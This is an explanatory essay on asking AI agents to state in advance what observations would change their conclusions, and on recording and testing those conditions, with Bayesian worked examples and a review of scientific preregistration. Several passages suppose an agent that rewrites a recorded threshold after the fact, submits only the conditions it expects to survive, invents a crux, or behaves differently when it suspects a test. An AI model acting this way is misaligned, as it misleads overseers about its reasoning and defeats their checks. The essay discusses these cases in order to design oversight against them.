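# Asking AI systems to state in advance what would change their minds

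## What update conditions, falsifiers and cruxes are

An update condition is a statement, made in advance, that a particular observation would change a belief or action in a particular way. Scientists and intelligence analysts use such statements to make themselves follow the evidence. An overseer (the person or system that checks what an AI system does) can likewise require an AI system to say, before it answers or acts, what would change its conclusion.

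Suppose a company has told a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its own, to free up space on a database server. The agent is about to delete a table of old customer records, and its stated reason is that no program has read the table since March. Because a deletion is hard to undo, the overseer holds the command and asks what the agent would have to see to stop. The agent could reply that if the access log shows a read by any program still in service, it will leave the table alone and report the program's name. That reply is an update condition, because it names something anyone can look up and commits the agent to a specific action if it is found. A reply that the agent would reconsider if new information came to light would commit it to nothing.

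Some research systems already work in roughly this way. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes ECLoop, software that surrounds an agent while it repairs code. For each reported fault, ECLoop lists what the agent must establish before it may take a committing step. A language model proposes the entries on the list but does not influence how the system enforces them.

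### Why a falsifier need not be a crux

A falsifier is an observation that would count heavily against a claim. A crux is a belief or fact that would change the conclusion or the action if it turned out otherwise. One finding often bears on both. For example, if the log shows that the invoicing program reads the old table at the end of every quarter, the agent's claim is false, and deleting the table would break the invoices.

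But suppose the log shows a single read in April, by a test script that staff retired in May. That entry falsifies the claim that no program has read the table since March, but the deletion is still right, because no program still in use needs the table. The deletion depended on this last claim, and the agent had offered the one about reads since March as a convenient substitute.

Now suppose the log is clean, but the latest backup fails to restore. The failed restore is no evidence against the claim about who has read the table, but the agent should still stop, because it would be destroying the only copy. The existence of a working backup is therefore a crux for the deletion. An overseer who asks only for falsifiers will hear about the log but not the backup. If the overseer asks only what would stop the deletion, they may never learn that the agent was wrong about the log, and that error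 could affect the agent's next decision.

Writers differ on whether cruxes belong to beliefs or to decisions. Bensinger, Raemon and gjm tie them to beliefs in a short definition on the web forum LessWrong. They define a crux for one belief as another belief that, if you changed your mind about it, would greatly change your mind about the first. Their example is the belief that it is raining, whose cruxes include feeling water fall from the sky and not being in a dream. Hardly anyone would think to list not being in a dream. The coding agent would be similarly unlikely to list being connected to the server it believes it is connected to, though its plan depends on it. No list of cruxes will be complete, and the missing ones tend to be those that everyone took for granted.

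The LessWrong post *finding cruxes help reality punch you in the face* argues for looking at decisions instead. A person can revise a view about philosophy or physics without doing anything differently, so a mistake there has no consequences and goes unnoticed, whereas a wrong daily decision causes problems that the person notices. *EvoBelief* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for AI agents that learn by testing their own hypotheses. An agent may run an experiment only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead it to different next actions. Under that rule, the coding agent would not search the log for retired scripts, since it would delete the table whatever it found.

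### Popper and the claim that forbids something

The idea that a claim should be open to refutation owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. The case did not seem to Popper to fit Adler's theory, but Adler immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority, without having seen the child. Popper also imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory attributes both acts to feelings of inferiority, which make the first man need to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Adler's admirers saw this ability to explain every case as a strength, but Popper came to see it as the theory's weakness, because no behaviour could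 have counted against it.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun's edge, visible only during an eclipse, should look slightly out of place. Arthur Eddington's eclipse expedition found the shift in 1919. If the shift had been definitely absent, the theory would have been refuted, and before Einstein everyone would have expected it to be absent. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain outcomes, and that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is." An agent's promise to reconsider in the light of new information does not rule out any outcome.

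Popper also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand," as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*. This matters because a defender can always rescue a theory afterwards by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory. After looking at the quarterly reads, for example, an agent could decide that the invoicing program does not really count as a user of the table. If the agent had named a condition in advance, it could still make that argument, but its overseer could see that the terms had changed.

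A single counterexample logically refutes a universal claim, but as Popper acknowledged, observations can also be wrong. The April entry in the log, for example, might have a faulty timestamp. This is why the definition above requires only that a falsifier count heavily against the claim. How heavily it counts depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation that is equally probable either way doesn't test the claim, however striking it looks.

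### Double crux

The word "crux" in this sense comes from the rationality community, a loose network of people, many of them readers of LessWrong, who practice reasoning better. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops for them, developed a technique for two people who disagree, and Duncan Sabien's essay *Double Crux* (2016) described it publicly. For example, one person might think middle-school students should wear uniforms, and another might disagree. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about, and that would change either person's mind about uniforms if that person turned out to be wrong about it. The statement might be "Uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another", which the supporter believes and the opponent doesn't.

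In Sabien's procedure, the pair first define their terms and find a specific test case. Each then lists cruxes alone before they compare, so that neither anchors on the other's thinking. They try out sentences of the form "It would take A, B, or C to make me stop believing X", which is nearly an update condition. Finally, they imagine learning the answer and notice whether either of them still hesitates. The goal is to agree on what would settle the original question, preferably something they can research or test, though agreement on the question itself is welcome.

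Sabien points out that people who want to win an argument have a reason to hide the structure of their beliefs, so that their opponent attacks points that don't matter. Double crux asks them to reveal that structure, on the grounds that each person knows much better than the other what their own beliefs rest on. An overseer who questions an AI system uses only half of the method, because only the system discloses anything. Nothing guarantees the good faith that Sabien lists as a prerequisite. The disclosure is also of little use unless the system has privileged knowledge of what its conclusions depend on.

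In the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, Sabien reports some preliminary success with the technique but acknowledges that no one has formally studied it. The technique has given the subject a vocabulary and a procedure, but it is not evidence that people who state their cruxes reason any better.

### People often do not know what would change their minds

The strongest objection, raised in the same community years before double crux had a name, is that the reason people give for rejecting an idea may not be their real one. *Is That Your True Rejection?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes people who dismiss an unfamiliar idea about future technology and, when pressed for a reason, say that its proponent has no PhD. Yudkowsky doubts that a PhD would help, because these listeners rejected the idea immediately for resembling science fiction or a doomsday cult, and only then looked for a justification.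 If the proponent had a doctorate, they would find another objection, such as that plenty of people have doctorates and the proponent should first get tenure at a major university. Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, spent six years writing up the technical details and earned a PhD for the work. Yudkowsky never heard that the critics who had asked for one changed their minds.

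"I would take this seriously if you had a PhD" is a specific update condition and easy to check, but the person who says it would still not take the idea seriously if you had one. A stated revision is the change of belief that someone says a piece of evidence would cause, and a measured revision is the change that follows when the evidence arrives. Yudkowsky argues that the two can differ even when the speaker is sincere.

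Sabien acknowledges that two people may settle the question they agreed on and find that one of them has not changed their mind, perhaps because of reasons neither had put into words. Some people also can't name a possible crux. Sabien writes in the original essay that on some topics a position soon starts to feel fundamental, with nothing underneath it to examine. Nickerson (1998), in the review *Confirmation Bias*, cites experiments by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which some participants could not say what evidence would be inconsistent with their own theories.

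Another difficulty is that many reasonable beliefs have no single crux. Sabien describes someone with eight considerations supporting a belief, any five of which would be enough. That person should still hold the belief after losing one of them. If an overseer demands the one fact that would overturn such a belief, an AI system may invent one. The overseer would do better to ask how far each consideration would shift the belief.

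An invented or mistaken answer is worse for an overseer than no answer. If an agent cannot say what would stop it, the overseer has at least been warned. A confident wrong answer leads the overseer to check the access log when the real weakness is in the backup.

### Easier to check, or less motivated

Motivated reasoning works towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours, stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Both wishes affect what people recall and which rules they apply. People who want to believe they will do well in their studies may remember their successes more readily than their failures, and build a theory of why their personality suits academic work. But in Kunda's account they need a justification "that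 would persuade a dispassionate observer", and they give up the conclusion if they cannot construct one.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, or give extra weight to, evidence for what one already believes. It can occur even when a person has no stake in the belief. Nickerson describes a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only successive even numbers. If the rule is really "any increasing numbers", every triplet they propose fits it, so they don't find out that their guess is wrong. Because confirmation bias doesn't depend on wanting a belief to be true, one can ask whether an AI model's reasoning favours its prior beliefs without first deciding whether the model wants anything. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by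 What It Is Not*, a study of language models, uses the term this way, to mean a systematic drift towards stronger agreement with the model's prior beliefs.

People who propose that AI systems should state update conditions may be hoping for either of two benefits. One is that the system's reasoning becomes easier to check. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, in a chain of thought. An overseer can read it or give it to a monitor, a model that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags problems. But a long argument is hard to judge and may leave things out. The experiments in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* did not rule out that a model had thought of something without writing it down. Checking an update condition, such as whether the invoicing program has read a table, is much easier. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal,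 Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts falsifiability among the verifiable properties that would justify trust in AI agents, though it argues for what such agents should be like and does not test any.

The other hoped-for benefit is that the system's reasoning will be less biased from the start. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, which Kunda reviews, people showed less bias if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Learning this after seeing the evidence, but before giving a judgment, had no effect. These results give some support for asking early, but expecting to justify a judgment is different from naming what would reverse it. Kunda also reports that appeals to accuracy left several biases in place and made at least one worse.

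Stating conditions in advance could make an AI's reasoning easier to check without making it less biased. The coding agent has orders to free up space, so its reasoning may favour deletion from the start. If it names the right condition, the overseer can check the log and catch the mistake, even if the agent's reasoning hasn't improved. But a biased reasoner may also choose biased conditions, promising to stop only if it finds something it doesn't expect to find. Motivated reasoners already try to look sound to Kunda's dispassionate observer, and a tidy list of conditions could become part of their justification.

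The question can also make the agent's reasoning more even-handed without helping the overseer. When asked what would stop it, the agent might search for reads of the table that it would otherwise have ignored, and drop the plan as a result. But if it wrote only that it would stop "if the table seems to be in use", the overseer has nothing to look up and cannot tell this agent from one that never searched.

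The request might even do harm. Nickerson's review finds that once people have taken a position, defending it becomes their main purpose. Asking a system for its conclusion together with the conditions for abandoning it may likewise fix the conclusion too soon. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) advises against general use of a prompt that encourages AI agents to commit, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. An overseer could then get conditions that are easy to check but reasoning that is more one-sided than before, so the two benefits, easier checking and less one-sided reasoning, need separate evidence. To test whether checking gets easier, researchers have to supply the evidence that a system named, compare the measured revision with the stated one, and see whether overseers catch more mistakes. To test whether the reasoning becomes less one-sided, they have to put the same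 questions to the same system with and without the request and compare its conclusions.

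## How a stated condition is elicited, recorded and tested

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues suggested that users could ask an AI agent to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They argue that developers cannot prevent every failure, so people need a way to find an agent's mistakes, much as reviewers scrutinise the work of human experts. The agent would also describe its evidence and tools, its criteria for vetting sources, and the weight it gave to conflicting findings, which they compare to the methods section of a scientific paper. In their view, a chain of thought is no substitute, because a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it had already reached. They also expect that if agents surpass human knowledge in some fields, evaluators will have to rely less on grading answers and more on checking whether claims are testable and the reasoning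 is consistent.

The passage does not specify what format the conditions should take, whether the agent should give them before or after reaching its conclusion, who should store them, or how to test them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says they should reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its example of what can go wrong is an assistant that hears "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Such an assumption is a crux for the action, but a model can notice it and ask about it without committing in advance to what an observation would change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

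Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice delegated to an AI system should be recorded with the condition under which it would have gone differently, in a form that a third party can test. Without such a condition in the record, nobody can tell the decision from a rubber stamp, an approval that would have been given whatever the facts were. An agent may make up a condition, but a third party can still test it and may find that it doesn't hold, which is impossible when no condition is recorded.

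### Asking for the condition

Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a web service uses more and more memory until it crashes. The agent suspects a memory leak in the cache, the part of the program that keeps recent results for reuse, and proposes to rewrite that code. Before allowing this, the overseer asks the agent what it believes the cause is, how confident it is, what observation would lower that confidence and to what level, and what it would then do differently. The agent replies that it is 80% sure the leak is in the cache. It says that if memory use still grows with the cache switched off, it will lower that figure to 18%, leave the cache alone and look elsewhere.

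Any of these answers can be flawed. If the agent claims only that the cache "plays a part", almost no result could contradict the claim, because nearly everything in the service involves the cache.

An AI system can inflate the probability it states. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents argue over a question, and each attaches an explicit prediction and a strength between 0 and 1 to every claim. Giovannelli and Kent expect an agent left to itself to inflate its strengths, and they rely on rival agents to attack the inflated ones. An overseer with only one agent has to use that agent's track record. About 80 in every 100 claims that the agent rates at 80% should turn out to be true.

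Even an honest probability reveals little about how easily the belief will move, so the overseer also asks what probability the system promises to move to if the condition is met. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the formula for coin tosses. An observer who starts with no view about a coin, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should expect heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Three heads in three tosses give 0.8, and so do 79 heads in 98. If ten tails follow, the observer who had seen three tosses should lower the probability to 0.27, but the one who had seen 98 should lower it only to 0.73.

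Most of the trouble comes from the observation. "If memory use looks abnormal" is too vague, because it lets the agent decide afterwards what normal is. Even "if memory still grows" needs a figure and a period, such as 50 megabytes in the hour after the engineer switches the cache off. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes a framework that deliberately breaks a cluster of servers and scores how an AI agent diagnoses and repairs it. Its tests can require a condition to hold without interruption for a set time, so that a momentary blip doesn't count.

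A trivial condition is no better. The agent would drop its claim "if the leak turns out to be somewhere else", but that condition just negates the claim and gives the engineer nothing to look up.

Other conditions are precise but impossible to check, perhaps because they depend on a log that the company has deleted. The overseer should decide beforehand how to treat a result that can't be read, and existing designs differ on this. In the framework of Odmark and colleagues, a test's writer can choose to count it as passed when the monitoring system is unreachable. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks an action if it cannot verify a condition about safety, authority or an irreversible effect. Blocking is the safer default for an agent about to delete or rewrite something.

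The hardest defect to catch is a condition that is specific and checkable but will never occur. The agent could promise to abandon its theory if memory use falls steadily for a week while the cache is running. The service is already crashing because memory use rises, so this promise doesn't put the theory at risk. One remedy is to have someone else choose the observation. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a similar standard for data analysis, under which scientists would use agents mainly to search for ways a claim can fail rather than to write the most compelling account of it. An overseer could ask a second agent with no stake in the cache theory to search for ways it could fail and choose the observation.

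The agent may also answer a different question from the one the overseer asked. Lumbroso uses a format with five parts for recording decisions: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence and the falsifier, which is supposed to be whatever would change the recommendation. In an audit of ten falsifiers written in live use, all ten gave the consequences of a mistake instead of what would reveal it. In the leak example, the equivalent would be replying that a wrong diagnosis would waste a day. This is a small sample from one practitioner's projects, but it suggests that providing a box labelled "falsifier" isn't enough to get one.

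### How far the belief should move

The promised probability is not a matter of taste. Once the agent has said how likely the observation is if its claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false, Bayes' rule fixes the answer. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

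An agent that is 80% sure a memory leak is in the cache has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Suppose it thinks that, if the leak is in the cache, memory would still grow with the cache off with probability 0.05, since there might be a second leak. If the leak is elsewhere, it puts that probability at 0.9. If memory does keep growing, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.9, or 1/18. Multiplying 4 by 1/18 gives odds of 0.22, which is a probability of 0.18. If memory stops growing, the ratio is 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, so the odds rise to 38 and the probability to 0.97.

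Now compare a weaker condition that the agent might have offered, that memory grows faster at night than by day.

| | Memory still grows with the cache off | Memory grows faster at night |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the leak is in the cache | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Probability if the leak is elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.056 | 0.75 |
| Belief if this is seen | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Belief if this is not seen | 0.97 | 0.82 |
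| Chance of seeing it | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Faster growth at night is an equally definite observation, and the agent expects to see it more often. But it would hardly change the agent's mind, because it is nearly as likely if the leak is in the cache as if it is somewhere else.

The chance of seeing growth with the cache off is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.22. Weighting the two possible later beliefs by their chances gives 0.22 × 0.18 + 0.78 × 0.97, or about 0.8, which is the starting belief. For any condition, a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule must expect its later belief, on average, to equal its present one, because if it expected a test to lower its confidence on average, it should lower its confidence now. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to test language models, because nobody should be able to predict from a model's present belief which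 way its next revision will go.

An overseer can use the same rule to find inconsistent promises before any evidence arrives. Suppose the agent says its belief will drop to 0.18 if memory keeps growing and stay at 0.8 if it doesn't. Those promises are consistent only if the agent thinks there is no chance that memory will keep growing. So the overseer should ask what the agent will believe in each case and how likely it thinks each case is.

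These extra answers also expose a condition that will never occur. If the agent gives an observation only a 1% chance, then failing to see it should raise the belief from 0.8 to just 0.806, so the agent expects to learn almost nothing. A low chance can also be honest. An agent that is 80% sure cannot consistently give more than about a 24% chance to an observation that would lower its belief to 0.18, because its belief in the remaining cases cannot rise above 1. For an agent that is 95% sure, the limit is about 6%. The more confident an agent is, the less often it should expect to see evidence that would lower its belief that far.

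Whether a change of belief matters depends on whether it would change what the agent does. Suppose that a correct rewrite of the cache saves three hours of work and a mistaken one wastes seven. Rewriting then saves time on average only if the agent's belief is above 0.7. Continued growth with the cache off would lower the belief to 0.18, and the agent would not do the rewrite. Faster growth at night would leave it at 0.75, so the agent could keep its promise about night-time growth and still go ahead as planned.

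The same figures give the value of a test. Rewriting immediately gains one hour on average (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7). If the engineer switches the cache off first, the agent will abandon the rewrite in 22 cases out of 100, and in 18 of those rewriting would have been a mistake. The average gain rises to 2.14 hours, so the test is worth running if it takes less than about 1.1 hours. Finding out when memory grows fastest is worth nothing, since no result would change the plan. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, give the general rule: pick the enquiry that most improves the expected value of the later decision, after subtracting the time and other resources it takes. They add that the rule can only rank enquiries the agent is able to make, so an agent without permission to switch the cache off may never propose the useful test.

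An agent that names several conditions can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent once we know where the leak is. Two graphs of the same memory readings, for example, are one piece of evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that multiplying the ratios anyway counts the shared evidence twice, and reports a forecasting method that corrects for this by giving each item 35% of its full weight.

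### Recording it where the agent cannot change it

The overseer now stores the agent's answers, with the time and the original task, somewhere the agent cannot edit. Otherwise an agent that has seen memory grow by 55 megabytes in the hour could restate its threshold as 60 instead of 50. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes one suitable arrangement, in which a supervising agent can add entries to a ledger but not remove them, and the agents doing the work cannot write to the ledger at all. Such precautions need not slow an agent down much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that making a tamper-evident record before each action added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

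A secure record can still be incomplete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) reports Zhao and colleagues' result that a record written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing from it. For example, an agent might think of ten conditions and submit only the one it expects to survive, and a secure ledger would then contain only that one. The overseer's own software should therefore log every request and reply, including discarded drafts. Zhao and colleagues also hold that people can check a claim about an agent only if they have fixed beforehand which records would settle it, who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The records may then support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

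Some designs already include a place to record such conditions. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, has a field for the specific changes, observations or failures that would require people to reopen the decision to accept an agent. The field excludes routine fluctuations, which people only monitor. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026), the software freezes the conditions that would invalidate a decision, along with the task, settings and rules in force at the time. If a condition is later met, the old decision stays on file but can no longer justify new actions. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies a similar idea to rules that an agent learns from experience, storing each rule with the tests meant to refute it and any later violations.

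An ordinary activity log would record that the agent switched the cache off, but not that the agent expected memory to stop growing. Liu and colleagues argue that an action's purpose isn't visible from the action itself, so an auditable trace has to include the pending decision, the evidence before and after the action, and the change in the evidence that the agent expected.

Keeping mistakes on file also lets later readers see which premise failed. Lumbroso maintains a widely used tool that frees disk space on the machines where programmers test their code. A draft decision record for the tool recommended that one option, which deletes stored tools, be switched to off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022. The published record keeps both the mistaken recommendation and the correction. Lumbroso claims only that a written premise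 gave the collaborator something to check, not that the record format caused anyone to notice the error.

### Waiting for the evidence, or supplying it

An overseer can wait and see whether the condition is met. Lyu and colleagues built software that automates this check. In their main example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, and waits for approval. The system stores the five conditions that justify the refund: the customer has received the order, the item is defective, nobody has refunded it yet, the amount is within the limit, and the agent has the authority to pay. Just before payment, the system rechecks any conditions that a change has affected. The refund still goes ahead if the limit has fallen to £90, but the system blocks it if the limit has fallen to £50 or another worker has already paid. If the item turns out not to be defective, the agent has to make a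 new plan.

In 210,000 simulated executions covering 15 kinds of change, the system produced the outcome that its developers had specified every time. A version that never rechecked released 126,000 actions that were no longer justified. A version that replanned after any change released none of these, but it also discarded all 84,000 actions that were still sound. The runs involved no language model, and developers rather than an agent wrote the conditions, so the result shows that software can enforce good conditions but not that an agent can supply them. The system also cannot make up for a condition that nobody listed.

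Enforcement also limits what an overseer learns. If software blocks the rewrite whenever memory grows with the cache off, the service is protected even if the agent doesn't revise its belief, but the overseer gets no evidence about whether the agent would have stopped by itself. That evidence matters for the next task, because nobody may have written the right rule for it.

Waiting is also slow. In the leak example, the agent expects the condition to be met in only about 22 cases out of 100, and only those cases test whether it gives up its theory when it should. An overseer would need about 90 similar investigations to collect 20 of them. How often the condition is met also helps to check the agent's confidence. If memory kept growing in 39 cases out of 100, and the agent's two likelihoods were right, only about 60% of its "80% sure" diagnoses would be correct.

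The alternative is to supply the evidence, sometimes by running the experiment, as the engineer does by switching the cache off. In a test environment, the overseer can also deliberately put the leak somewhere else. Odmark and colleagues do this with other faults, so they know the true cause each time and can compare it with the agent's diagnosis. Their framework also records the hypotheses the agent forms during an investigation. Before any run, the researchers wrote down which results would make them continue, scale back or change direction.

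The overseer can also present the agent with a counterfactual, an altered version of the case in which the test result shows memory still growing. This takes little effort and works even for conditions that would rarely be met in practice. But the agent may notice something artificial about the result and discount it, or behave with unusual care because it suspects a test. Liu and colleagues make the general point that questioning another agent can alter the behaviour under study, so evaluators have to interpret any answer together with the conditions that produced it.

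### Comparing the promise with what the agent does

Suppose the engineer switches the cache off, memory keeps growing, and the agent now puts the probability that the leak is in the cache at 0.55. It promised 0.18. To find out how much of the promised revision it made, we can compare the two shifts in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

share of the promised shift = (measured log odds − starting log odds) / (promised log odds − starting log odds)

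The starting log odds are 1.39, the promised log odds are −1.50 and the measured log odds are 0.20. The agent promised to move by 2.89 and moved by 1.19, which is about 41% of the promised shift. A share of 100% would mean the agent moved as far as it had promised, and a negative share would mean it became more confident in the cache theory after seeing evidence against it.

The logarithm matters most for beliefs near 0 or 1. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of being wrong, while moving from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces it by only 2%, even though both are changes of one percentage point. On the log-odds scale, evidence with a given likelihood ratio moves a belief by the same amount wherever the belief starts.

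*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale to study language models. It compares how far a model's belief moves with how far it should move, given the probabilities the model itself assigns to a piece of evidence under two rival claims. In the small models for which the paper lists figures, beliefs moved by roughly 30% to 48% of the expected amount. The paper's main measure is the correlation between expected and observed shifts, which would be perfect even for a model that always moved 41% of the expected amount. An overseer who wants to know whether a model moves the full amount therefore needs the percentage as well. The paper also reads beliefs from the probabilities that a model gives to particular words, whereas an overseer would usually ask for a number. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the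 measure to beliefs that a model states in words.

A share of 41% does not by itself show that the agent is clinging to its theory. The agent may have overstated how much the test would show, in which case 0.18 was the mistake and 0.55 is reasonable. Or it may have learned something since then, such as that the switch disables only half of the cache. The overseer can ask a fresh copy of the model, which has not seen the result, how likely continued growth would be if the theory is true and if it is false. If the fresh copy gives the original 0.05 and 0.9, the agent's later belief is hard to defend. If the agent says the switch was faulty, the engineer can check it.

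The promised action needs to be checked separately from the predicted belief. At 0.55 the agent is below its threshold of 0.7, so it should still leave the cache alone. If it does, it has acted as promised, even though its belief is far from the 0.18 it predicted. An agent could also report a belief of exactly 0.18 and then rewrite the cache anyway, which would be worse.

What the overseer learns also depends on whether the agent can see its earlier promise when the result comes in. An agent that can see it may report 0.18 simply because it said it would, which shows the overseer that it keeps its word. Hiding the promise lets the overseer check whether it accurately forecast how the agent responds to evidence. Knowing that the agent keeps its word may be enough to control a particular action. But someone who wants to use the condition to understand the agent's reasoning should hide the promise,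 because they need the forecast to be accurate.

Lumbroso proposes testing a stated condition by hiding it from the model. In the example, a model decides how a phone app should keep its users logged in. It recommends short-lived access tokens, and the record states that it would choose ordinary server-side sessions instead if a security review required the company to be able to cut a user off at the next request. Someone who took no part in the decision reads only the record and predicts what the model would choose if the review did require this, and what it would choose if only the app's colours changed. A tester then gives the same model the original task afresh, with and without each change, and compares its choices with the predictions.

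If the model sticks with tokens where the reader predicted a switch, the condition may have been invented, or the model may have been right to ignore it. If the model switches because of the colours, its choice may depend on something nobody recorded, or its answers may vary between runs. Lumbroso therefore asks for repeated runs where behaviour varies, and treats a mismatch as a reason to investigate rather than a verdict. When the record is too vague for the reader to predict anything, the tester reports that separately and doesn't count it as a prediction of no change, so an agent gains nothing by being vague. A correct prediction shows that the reader could forecast the model's choice from the record, but not that the reasons in the record are true.

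Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case, though more than a thousand decision records from about seventy projects are available for it.

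## What preregistration does for scientists and AI research agents

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the data, usually in a public registry that dates the entry. Scientists have done this for decades, and researchers have compared their results with those of scientists who did not. A full plan is a kind of update condition because it specifies the measurement, the statistical test, and which results will count as support for the hypothesis.

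### The freedom that a plan removes

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a breathing exercise improves memory. The psychologist could test how well people recall words or recognise faces, either straight after the exercise or the next day. The analysis could include or exclude participants who dozed off. All of these choices are defensible, but they become a problem if the psychologist makes them after looking at the results.

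The usual standard for a positive finding is a p-value below 0.05. If the exercise does nothing, a single test chosen beforehand will meet that standard by luck 5% of the time. Someone who tries k independent tests and reports the best will meet it with probability 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. This practice, called p-hacking, doesn't require dishonesty, because a choice made after seeing the data can feel as reasonable as one made before. If only the women improved, the psychologist can also change the hypothesis and present that result as the original prediction. This is called HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known".

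If a planned test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16. A reader who gave the exercise even odds of working should be 94% sure it works after seeing that result. With twenty tests to choose from, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6, even if the psychologist always finds something when the effect is real. The same reader should then be at most 61% sure, although the published p-value looks the same.

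Preregistration removes both freedoms, as long as somebody compares the paper with the plan. The psychologist may still explore the data, but has to label any findings from that as exploratory. Preregistration does not stop journals from rejecting the study if the exercise doesn't work.

In a registered report, reviewers read the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before the results exist, so someone other than the author judges whether the planned test could fail. If the plan is good, the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever it finds, and a null result no longer prevents publication. Reviewers later check that the authors kept to the plan.

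### Fewer positive results, for more than one possible reason

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

A 96% rate of supported hypotheses would be hard to reach honestly. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only 80% of them. But the gap between 96% and 44% reflects more than p-hacking. Registered reports also remove the publication bias against null results, and researchers may choose the format for risky ideas or for repeating findings they doubt. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain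 part of the gap.

Two other comparisons found smaller gaps. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found that 64% of results were positive in preregistered psychology papers and 79% in others. Toth and colleagues (2021) found 48% and 66%. Both comparisons included some registered reports in the preregistered group, so neither isolates the effect of preregistering a plan without a journal accepting the paper in advance.

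A later comparison left out registered reports. It paired each of 193 preregistered psychology studies, all of which had earned a prize or a journal's badge for preregistering, with an ordinary study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The gap in positive results disappeared, with 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were a little smaller in the preregistered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The preregistered studies looked better planned. 55% of them included a calculation of how many participants were needed, against 23% of the ordinary ones, and their median sample was 216 people, against 116.

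The finding of no difference doesn't rule out a moderate reduction in positive results, because the 99% confidence interval for their rate in the preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%. Larger samples could also have hidden a fall in false positives by detecting more real effects, though adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They divided the trials at the year 2000, when the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened and trials of this kind had to start declaring their main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

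That is a drop from 57% to 8%, and neither industry funding nor a change in the use of placebos accounts for it. But patients in the later trials may have received better ordinary care, leaving less for a new drug to improve, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. The timing of the drop fits registration well, but it would also fit anything else that changed around 2000.

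In none of these comparisons were scientists randomly assigned to register or not. Psychologists who preregister may already be more careful than their colleagues, and that alone would explain their larger samples. Authors who expect a null result have a special reason to want a registered report. A randomised test would take scientists with studies ready to run, make a random half of them register, and compare what the two groups reported.

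### When nobody checks the plan

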